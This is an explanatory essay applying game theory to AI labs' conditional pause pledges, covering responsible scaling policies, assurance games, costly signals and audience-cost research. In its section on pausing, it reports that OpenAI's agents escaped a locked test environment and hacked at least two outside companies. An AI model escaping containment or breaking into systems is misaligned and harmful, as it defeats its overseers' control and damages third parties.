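# What makes an AI lab's promise to pause believable to its rivals

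## What a conditional pause pledge is and why rivals doubt it

A conditional pause pledge is a company's promise to stop or delay training or releasing AI models if a stated condition is met. Usually the condition is that a model gains a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards ready for it. The relevant companies, often called labs, are the few that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, among others, have also published safety policies.

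Staff, customers, regulators and competitors all read these documents, but competitors matter most to whether a pledge can slow a race. A lab that pauses alone may even make matters worse. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

### The parts of a pledge

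In the simplest form of a conditional pause pledge, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay if it needs time to implement them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could spread expert-level advice on producing weapons. Real pledges have more parts, and a rival would want to read all of them.

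The first part of a conditional pause pledge is its trigger. The lab describes a level of model ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and someone must then determine whether a model has crossed it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects many such thresholds, which range from a test score to a paragraph of prose. xAI's criterion for deploying a system is a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. Amazon's threshold for automated research is a model that can replace human researchers and develop frontier models from start to finish. Anthropic has two alternative tests for the same danger: either its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or AI progress is running, or about to run, at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Anyone with access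 to a model can rerun a benchmark, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish that the pace of progress has doubled, and Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its policy also lets Anthropic decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

A pledge also includes the promised action, discussed below, and sometimes a condition on rivals. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends a very high level of security for models that could automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

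An escape clause releases a lab from a binding pledge in stated circumstances. METR suggested one when it first introduced responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later led Anthropic's rewriting of its RSP, quotes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could continue if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had run out of other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's current wording is less demanding. Where the company leads the field, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. Readers disagree over whether to infer an escape clause where a text has none. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier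 formula that promised delay "if needed" and remarked that it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for when nobody else is delaying.

Finally, whether rivals can believe the pledge depends almost entirely on the lab's power to rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so a competitor might get no advance notice.

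### Pausing, delaying and pacing

Halting training is the strongest action a lab might promise, because the lab doesn't make a more capable model during the halt. OpenAI paused training for a time in the summer of 2026, though in response to an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the company's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced it to pause training.

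Delaying a release gives up less than halting development, because staff can still use the finished model internally, including to help build its successor. A competitor who watches only the market will see restraint while the lab's position improves. In an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) listed commitments to halt development as a separate element, and anyone reading a pledge should distinguish them from promises about release.

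Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Daniel Eth's blunter comparison of a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car.

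The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the difference between pausing and pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two, and a firm that paces keeps to *g*. A pause is easier for a suspicious competitor to verify because a training run has either stopped or not, whereas a lab's claim to be going slower than it could depends on how fast it could have gone, which nobody has observed.

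### An assurance, not a threat

A pause pledge assures a competitor that if it holds back, the lab making the pledge will not use the opening to get ahead. Unlike a threat, which never has to be carried out if it works, an assurance that works must still be kept. The lab has to hold back just when cheating is most attractive, because its rival has stopped.

Different readers can take the same document as an assurance or a threat. In his essay, Amodei offered restraint to American competitors but also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw the whole American debate as an attempt to contain their country.

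### The game between two labs

Suppose two labs each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. The illustrative payoffs below come in two versions, one for a reciprocating lab, which wants mutual restraint, and one for an opportunistic lab, which would exploit a rival's restraint.

| Payoff to the lab | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 3 | −2 |
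| Lab races | 2 if reciprocating, 4 if opportunistic | 1 |

Both kinds of lab would rather pause together than race each other, and both do worst if they pause alone. They differ only in what they would do once their rival has paused.

Let *p* be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will pause. Pausing is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, to a reciprocating lab. Such a lab pauses only if 5*p* − 2 is at least 1 + *p*, which requires *p* to be at least 3/4. A lab that sincerely wants a joint pause will therefore still race if it thinks its rival has a two-in-three chance of pausing.

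For an opportunistic lab, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Pausing would be at least as good only if *p* were 3/2 or more, which is impossible, so the lab races even when it is certain that its rival will pause. Only a penalty can change its choice. If it faces a penalty of *c* for racing after it promised to pause, it pauses once *c* reaches 3 − 2*p*. That threshold is 1 when the lab is certain that its rival will pause, and 1.5 when it puts the chance at 3/4. A lab can arrange such a penalty in advance, which theorists call tying its hands, or it can try to prove its intentions by taking on a sunk cost at the outset.

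Two opportunistic labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would keep going even if it were sure the other would pause. If the labs are reciprocating, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and both would pause if each trusted the other to do so. Axios used "prisoner's dilemma" in its headline on the grounds that any lab that slows alone risks defeat. But pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games, so that risk doesn't show which one the labs are in. To determine that, one would have to know whether each lab would pause if it were sure the others would.

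Researchers disagree about which game describes the race, mostly because they differ on how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence. If both judge the harm from losing control to be low enough, racing is the only stable outcome. The range of conditions where this holds includes the prisoner's dilemma and is widest when the two states are evenly matched. When they judge the harm to be greater, they can end up in the assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to keep going. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, two labs could be playing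 both games at once.

The labs may also prefer racing together to pausing together, in which case a pledge offers neither of them anything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this sort in each round, giving each player 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. The game is a dilemma only because the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety has the higher expected payoff once the risk exceeds about 13%.

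Karnofsky rejects the idea that the race is a coordination problem. But he says slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be assured that the rest of the field would too, which he finds implausible. In the terms used here, that sounds like a reciprocating lab whose *p* is well under 3/4.

An announcement that a lab can make and break without penalty is cheap talk, and the table shows why it achieves so little. An opportunistic lab would announce a pause in order to race alone for a payoff of 4. A reciprocating lab that had lost confidence and decided to race would also want its rival to pause, since it gets 2 if the rival pauses and 1 if the rival races. Every lab gains from being believed, whatever it intends, so the announcement does not help a rival tell which kind of lab is making it. This argument goes back to the game theorist Robert Aumann. Talk can still help two labs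 that already trust each other agree on a date for the pause.

A lab outside the pledge can raise the confidence that a reciprocating lab needs before it will pause. Suppose a third developer keeps racing, which reduces the value of a joint pause by *k* and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A reciprocating lab now needs *p* to be at least 3/(4 − *k*). If *k* is a half, the required confidence rises from 75% to about 86%. If *k* is more than 1, the lab races however much it trusts its partner, because its payoffs are now those of an opportunist. Chinese developers are the outsiders American labs mention most. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "Development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. The size of *k* depends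 on what such labs can do as well as what they want. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) describes delays at Tencent, which would lower *k* for a joint American pause for as long as they last.

### The rival's three doubts

A competitor reading a pledge has to estimate *p* from it, and that estimate can go wrong at three points.

A competitor cannot be sure that the lab will want to keep its promise, because it cannot see the lab's payoffs, and these may change between the promise and the trigger. The evidence of danger will probably be unclear at that point too. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky writes, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab in that position would weigh a definite commercial loss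 against a danger that its own staff dispute.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is the best guide here because its firms can observe and respond to each other over time. If the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Capability grows at rate 1 when a firm races and *g* when it paces itself, so racing adds (1 − *g*)*α* to a firm's profit growth if it races alone, but only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) if both race. The model compares its measure of disaster risk with these two quantities. Below the lower one, firms cannot sustain pacing. Above the higher one, a race by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between them, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and a firm cannot bring about pacing, the better one, merely by slowing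 down. In one numerical example where the rival never stops racing, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once.

All this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so a firm that cheats gets no time alone in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment. A firm that cheats now builds a lead while its rival is still pacing, and keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts to race. In the middle range of risk, provided the hazard never climbs too high, pacing survives only if the hidden period is shorter than a critical length, at which cheating and pacing are equally profitable. Pacing survives any delay when risk is high enough, but fails even without a delay when risk is low. This is a problem for pause pledges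 because internal models are what a competitor is least likely to see.

A lab can change its pledge before the trigger arrives without breaking it. Anthropic's change log lists nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause. The old policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always had the right to make this change and had said so in the text. A competitor who had read the text closely would therefore have discounted the pledge from the start. Suppose it saw a nine in ten chance that Anthropic would want to keep its word, and a four in five chance that the pledge would still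 be in place when needed. If the two are independent, the probability *p* that Anthropic would pause is 0.72, and a reciprocating competitor races.

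## How a costly signal can make a promise believable

A lab can try to raise its rival's estimate of *p* by tying its hands or by taking on a sunk cost. Political scientists call the first "commitment" and the second "signalling". According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writers often confused the two until the political scientist James Fearon separated them in the 1990s. Most of this theory grew out of the study of war, where the usual problem is making a threat believable. Parts of it work differently for an assurance.

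### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained commitment by imagining a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, since any buyer would say it. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying the house for $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He would therefore refuse that price, and a seller who can inspect the bet knows this, so the buyer gains by limiting his own choices.

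A lab could bind itself to a pause by arranging to lose more from racing than it would gain. Schelling's conditions for making such a commitment work are strict, though. Anyone who stakes a reputation needs publicity, because onlookers have to see both the promise and whether it was kept. The commitment should also leave little room for discretion, since any loophole the other side can see will weaken it. Schelling wrote this about threats, but it applies at least as well to an escape clause in a promise. It also helps if nobody can change the negotiator's instructions. In one of Schelling's examples, a negotiator can hold firm because his board of directors has fixed his limit and cannot meet again for several months. A lab's promise is weaker in this respect if its board can approve a new policy next week.

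Some promises are about conduct that nobody else can observe. One of Schelling's examples is a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". He suggested writing such bargains in terms of something measurable, even if it isn't what the parties care about. A promise to pace AI development has the same problem. A cap on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, although it would miss gains from better algorithms.

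It also matters who collects the penalty. Suppose a lab would gain 1 by racing but must pay an outsider 2 if it does. The outsider gets nothing if the lab keeps its word, so it would waive the penalty for a fee of 0.5, and the lab would still gain 0.5 by racing. Schelling saw this weakness in the house bet, where the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer. A rival lab would demand a larger fee to waive the penalty. In the two-lab game, it gets 3 from a joint pause and −2 from pausing alone, so it would want at least 5 to let the other lab race while it paused. Schelling similarly distinguished promises from other commitments because a promise binds the promiser to the party that relies on it. This is why he counted a corporation's "right" to be sued as an advantage. A company that could not be sued for its debts would struggle to borrow.

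### The condition for a believable pledge

A lab that secretly breaks its pledge gains *g*, and loses *c* if others catch it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating is then worth *g* − *dc* more on average than keeping the pledge, so the pledge holds if *dc* is greater than *g*. In the two-lab game, an opportunistic lab whose rival has paused gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so *g* is 1. If *c* is 2, the chance of detection has to exceed one half.

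A lab with a revision right can also escape the pledge by openly rewriting it, at a penalty *r* that might consist of bad press and a few resignations. The lab will choose the less damaging option, so the effective penalty is the lower of *dc* and *r*, and the pledge holds only if both exceed *g*. The table shows the results for *g* = 1 and *c* = 2.

| Chance of detection *d* | Cost of rewriting *r* | *dc* | Effective penalty | Does the pledge hold? |
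|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Rewriting impossible | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.8 | Rewriting impossible | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | No |

In the last two rows, going from good to perfect inspection makes no difference. An honest lab that can easily change its policy has no need to cheat, so outside evaluators would only confirm that it was following its current policy.

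The calculation assumes that a lab gains as much from rewriting its pledge as from cheating in secret. That is too pessimistic if the rival can respond quickly. The rival would see an open rewrite and start racing again, and if it could do so at once, the lab would end up with 1 instead of the 3 it had. If the rival needs months to restart a large training run, the lab keeps most of its gain. A long notice period, which Anthropic's RSP does not guarantee, can therefore protect a pledge even when *r* is small.

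A rival has to guess at most of these quantities. Its estimate *p* is the probability it assigns to *g* being below the effective penalty. Suppose it thinks there is a three in four chance that *g* is 1 and a one in four chance that *g* is 3. An effective penalty of 1.6 would restrain the lab only if *g* is 1, so *p* is 0.75, just enough for a reciprocating rival to pause. Raising the penalty to 2.5 would not change *p*, but raising it above 3 would take *p* to 1.

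### Penalties imposed by an audience

The penalty for backing down can come from a domestic audience instead of a contract. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who would not fight therefore do best to back down early, while the cost is low, so a leader who stays in the contest reveals something about their resolve. In the model, observable military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships.

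By the same logic, a lab with outspoken staff and public shareholders could make a more believable pledge than a secretive lab could, provided that the staff and shareholders would object to a breach. But the analogy is weak on timing, because audience costs build up in a crisis while everyone is watching the same confrontation, whereas years may pass between a pause pledge and its trigger. Over those years, staff leave and journalists lose interest. Unless the lab keeps repeating its promise in public, *c* may shrink as the trigger approaches.

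Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasted audience costs, which tie a leader's hands by penalizing backing down, with sunk costs such as the expense of mobilizing troops. Leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Real signals often combine the two effects. Mobilization costs money whatever happens, but it also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chances of winning. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled both effects together and found that leaders could bluff.

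Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states rarely tie their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. Reiter says every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. He limits the argument to commitments to fight and expects people to accept more binding rules where inflexibility is less dangerous. A lab that fears pausing for a false alarm and losing its market has a similar reason to avoid binding itself, though its fear is milder than a government's fear of nuclear war.

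Reiter also finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, after accounting for the treaties' flexible wording. A lab could likewise have a perfect record of following its own policy without ever having given anything up, if the policy has enough escape clauses.

### Why paying up front may prove nothing

The theory of sunk costs as signals comes from the economist Michael Spence. In the basic example in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), employers cannot tell which applicants are productive. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half, perhaps because they find studying easier, and it teaches neither group anything useful. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Either kind of worker would gain 1 from the higher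 wage, but the education would cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can rely on it to identify them.

The signal works because it costs less for the senders it is meant to identify than for others. That difference in cost has to outweigh any difference in what the two groups stand to gain. The workers in Spence's model all gain the same amount from a higher wage, but labs do not all gain the same amount from a rival's trust.

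Suppose a rival will race unless a lab can persuade it to pause. Persuading it would raise a reciprocating lab's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. An opportunistic lab would race while its rival paused, so its payoff would rise from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If the lab tries to prove its sincerity by spending money it can't recover, the reciprocating lab will spend at most 2, while the opportunistic lab will spend up to 3. Any payment large enough to deter the opportunistic lab would also deter the reciprocating one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the money spent. Assurances differ in this way from threats, where the sincere party often has more to gain from being believed. A cheat has more to gain from a believed assurance because it gets all the benefits of being trusted and also gains from betraying that trust.

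One fix is to choose a signal that costs more for a lab that wants speed. Suppose the signal costs a reciprocating lab *s* and an opportunistic lab *m* times as much. The reciprocating lab will send it if *s* is no more than 2, and the opportunistic lab will refuse if *ms* is more than 3. Both conditions can hold only if *m* is greater than 1.5. If *m* is 2, any *s* above 1.5 and up to 2 will separate the labs. Cash cannot separate them because it costs both the same. A lab might send a suitable signal by leasing most of its chips to outside scientists for two years, because a lab that intends to race has a better use for them. But it would have to be unable to get the chips back or buy replacements during the lease.

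Only a narrow range of payments is workable, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) suggests. The paper uses evolutionary game theory to study how developers show that their work is good for society. A developer can send a cheap signal without changing its behaviour, but it may not survive in the market if it sends an expensive one. Rosenstock adds that a statement of ethical commitment becomes informative only if developers who make such statements behave differently from those who don't, and companies that learn what observers are looking for will have a reason to fake it.

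The other solution is a penalty that applies only if a lab breaks its pledge. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of lab would be willing to make the pledge and both would keep it, so the rival could trust the pledge even though it still could not tell which kind of lab it was facing.

### Four kinds of cost

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in whether the signaller bears the cost at the outset or later, and in whether the cost depends on the signaller keeping its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differences can be combined to give four kinds of signal. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have since applied the scheme to AI. The table gives hypothetical examples for a lab.

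| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Effect of keeping the pledge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | None | A large donation to safety research |
| Reducible | At the outset | The lab recovers some or all of it | A deposit returned after a pause |
| Instalment | Later | None | Yearly fees for outside evaluators |
| Tied hands | Later | The lab never has to pay | Damages for breach of contract |

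Quek's example of instalment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The cost of building the base is sunk, but the United States then has to pay to guard and maintain it for decades. If a signaller can stop making such payments, its commitment to keep paying is another promise that others may doubt. His example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters. The government pays for them up front and recovers part of the expense if it goes to war, because fewer of its citizens die. For a reducible cost to support a pause pledge, the lab would have to recover its money by pausing.

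One arrangement can involve several of these costs. A lab that pays for evaluators to work inside its offices incurs an instalment cost. Judging by the two-lab numbers, the spending itself should not reassure a rival. The evaluators' presence should matter to the rival because it raises *d*.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

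| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Quek concludes that only reducible costs make a threat more credible when the cost is low. The first column is a reason for caution, because everyone in it read about a threat that cost nothing, yet the averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone moved the answers by more than a point. Reducible costs had the lowest average at no cost, and even at low cost they scored below tied hands at no cost. At high cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. Quek's respondents were also judging threats, so their greater faith in a country that had sunk a high cost does not contradict the argument that sunk costs fail for assurances.

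### Reassurance in stages

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how rivals who distrust each other can come to cooperate. In Kydd's account, a trustworthy state can earn its rival's trust by making a gesture that is too costly for a state planning to exploit its rival, but not so costly that a trustworthy one would refuse. Kydd used this to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's military concessions helped to end the Cold War. Schelling had similarly suggested dividing a bargain into small parts. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, neither may dare to go first, but they can safely take turns giving small sums.

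In the two-lab game, suppose each lab thinks the other is equally likely to be reciprocating or opportunistic. A reciprocating lab will agree to a single, all-or-nothing pause only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to be reciprocating, so it races. Now suppose the contest has two stages, with 45% of every payoff at stake in the first and 55% in the second. Each lab sees what the other did in the first stage before choosing in the second. A reciprocating lab pauses in the second stage only if both labs paused in the first, and an opportunistic lab always races then.

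A reciprocating lab that pauses in the first stage gets a total of 3 against another reciprocating lab. Against an opportunistic lab, it loses 0.9 in the first stage and gains 0.55 in the second, for a total of −0.35. Pausing averages 1.325, compared with 1.225 for racing from the start, so the reciprocating lab pauses. An opportunistic lab would average 1.6 by pausing first and cheating later, but 1.675 by racing immediately, so it races. The first stage therefore reveals each lab's type, and two reciprocating labs can go on to pause together even though neither had enough confidence at the start.

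With these payoffs and even odds, the first stage has to account for about 43% to 50% of the stakes. Below that range, an opportunistic lab will cooperate in the first stage and cheat in the second, while above it the first step is too dangerous for a reciprocating lab. Small trust-building measures, such as sharing safety research or delaying a minor release, would fall well below the range. And if most of the advantage in AI comes late, when models begin to build their successors, there may be no early stage worth cheating on.

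### When the prize outgrows the penalty

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the extreme case, in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. This means that it could use any form of power to get its way and could keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But rival governments might attack first if they believed the United States was about to gain one, so it would want to assure them that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival.

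In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose war would cost the state 2, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would pay up to 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 12, because peace also lets it exploit its advantage. Sunk costs therefore can't show that a state is restrained, for the same reason as in the two-lab game but by a much larger margin. Instalment costs can't either, because an aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready.

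In the model, tied hands can work only if the penalty for exploitation is at least as large as the prize. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that high. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish a state by treating it worse in later dealings, and a state that dominated the world would have little reason to care. So as the technology becomes more powerful, the prize (*g*) rises while the penalty (*c*) may fall. They accept that destroying a good reputation would still do a state some harm, but they think the harm would probably be too small to make the promise credible on its own.

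They are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. But if it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. To avoid this, it could deposit assets that it can keep using, such as AI chips that it operates remotely in another country, where the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be enormous, and a state with a decisive advantage might take it back by force.

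A state's intentions may also change after it has sent the signal. A new government may be more aggressive than the last, or the same leaders may be tempted to exploit the rival once they have the power. In the model, the rival refrains from war only if the probability of such a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. If exploitation is ten times as bad as war, the rival goes to war when that probability is more than one in ten.

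Patell and Guest write about governments, and only some of their reasoning applies to companies. Their argument that sunk costs fail to make a promise believable does apply, because it depends only on the cheat having more to gain from being trusted than the sincere party, which is true of the two labs. A company is also at least as likely as a government to change its intentions, since it can replace its chief executive or bring in new investors.

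Rival labs may also be harder to reassure than rival states. A state has good reason to accept some risk in trusting its adversary because the alternative is to start a war, whereas a lab that distrusts its competitor can carry on as before. Even a lab that is willing to pause if its rival does will therefore need to be quite confident in that rival first, and it would need more confidence if pausing alone hurt it more.

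The claim that penalties are too small is the least certain to apply to companies. Courts can enforce a contract against a company or freeze its assets, however well its models perform. If breaking the contract would bring the company a few months' lead and some extra customers, the damages could be set high enough to exceed the gain. But a lab may believe that recursive self-improvement will make a few months' lead permanent. The prize would then seem closer to the one Patell and Guest describe, and larger than any sum the lab could afford to put at risk. Patell and Guest also note that Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese lab that thinks this way would consider what Washington intends as well as what the company has promised.

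A similar doubt applies to a lab's investors, customers and staff. If the lab broke its pledge, investors would own part of whatever it gained, and customers would get a more capable model sooner. Staff who hold shares would also profit, even if some of them resigned in protest. These groups might punish a breach only lightly, or even reward it.

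## Whether audience costs exist

A public pledge binds a lab only if somebody would punish it for breaking the pledge. Fearon's model assumes that an audience will impose this punishment. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, notes that Fearon showed how audience costs would affect a crisis without specifying what would produce them. Since Fearon, political scientists have looked for these costs, mostly in disputes between governments. In surveys, people readily disapprove of leaders who make empty threats. Researchers have had much more trouble finding real crises in which a leader was punished for an empty threat, or in which an adversary gave way because it expected the leader to be punished for not following through.

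### Tomz's experiment

Comparing real leaders who carried out their threats with others who backed down is unreliable, because their crises and adversaries also differed. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by inventing a crisis and varying what the president said. About 1,100 American adults read that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbor. Details varied at random, such as whether the invader was a dictatorship or a democracy and whether its army was strong or weak.

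Some respondents then read that the president had said the United States would stay out. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders out by force. In both versions the president sent no troops and the invasion succeeded, so only the president's statement differed. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat.

Tomz treated this gap as the audience cost. He found it in a wide range of circumstances, and it was larger when the president escalated further before backing down. When he asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or general incompetence.

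Other researchers have obtained the same basic result. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment and three other well-known ones in seven democracies and found that the results generally held.

The gap doesn't show whether a president would carry out a threat, because that also depends on how voters would react if the president did. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) made this objection to Tomz's study and reported two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Suppose a president's approval would fall to 44% after backing down and to 40% after a war. Voters would punish the president for backing down, but the president would lose even more approval by going to war.

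A lab's investors may dislike a broken promise to pause, but dislike six months without a new model even more. Their disapproval of the broken promise would then do nothing to hold the lab to it.

### Inconsistency and belligerence

Tomz's two presidents differed in consistency, but also in that only one had threatened war, and some people object to such a threat whether or not war follows. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, called this reaction a belligerence cost and set out to separate it from the inconsistency cost, the penalty for saying one thing and doing another. Separating the two requires a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. The approval ratings below are invented to show the arithmetic.

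| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 60% |
| Threatened force and used it | 51% |
| Threatened force and backed down | 44% |

Tomz's method compares the top and bottom rows and gives an audience cost of 16 points. But 9 of those points separate the top row from the middle one, where the president was consistent, so only the other 7 are a penalty for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on who the leader's supporters are. Their method also has a weakness, because the president in the middle row fought a war as well, and some respondents may have disliked the war more than the threat.

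*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the scenarios in earlier experiments mixed up different reasons for disapproving of a leader. It considers incompetence alongside belligerence and inconsistency.

A promise to pause is not belligerent, at least towards the lab's own staff and customers, so only the inconsistency cost carries over. In the invented example, the cost would then start at 7 points instead of 16. Some of the lab's audience may also have thought the promise foolish when the lab made it, and they would be relieved if the lab dropped it.

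In *Promises or Policies?* (2012; final version published 2014), Chaudoin used a survey experiment on international trade agreements to test whether people care more about consistency or about the policy itself. People with no opinion on trade objected when told that a president's decision broke an agreement, while those with a definite view reacted little.

This is a problem for a pause pledge, because the people with the most power over a lab are likely to have definite views on pausing already. They include engineers who joined to build more capable models and investors who paid for them. The members of the public who might object to a broken promise in itself are the least likely to have read it.

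### Called bluffs in real crises

Survey respondents read about a threat just before judging the leader, but real voters may have forgotten it or never heard it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) therefore looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945. They searched a large database for democracies that threatened authoritarian states and picked the cases that looked most favorable to the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum.

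The most convincing evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear example. Punishment by a public that wanted war would be much weaker evidence, because that public would be angry at a weak policy even without a threat.

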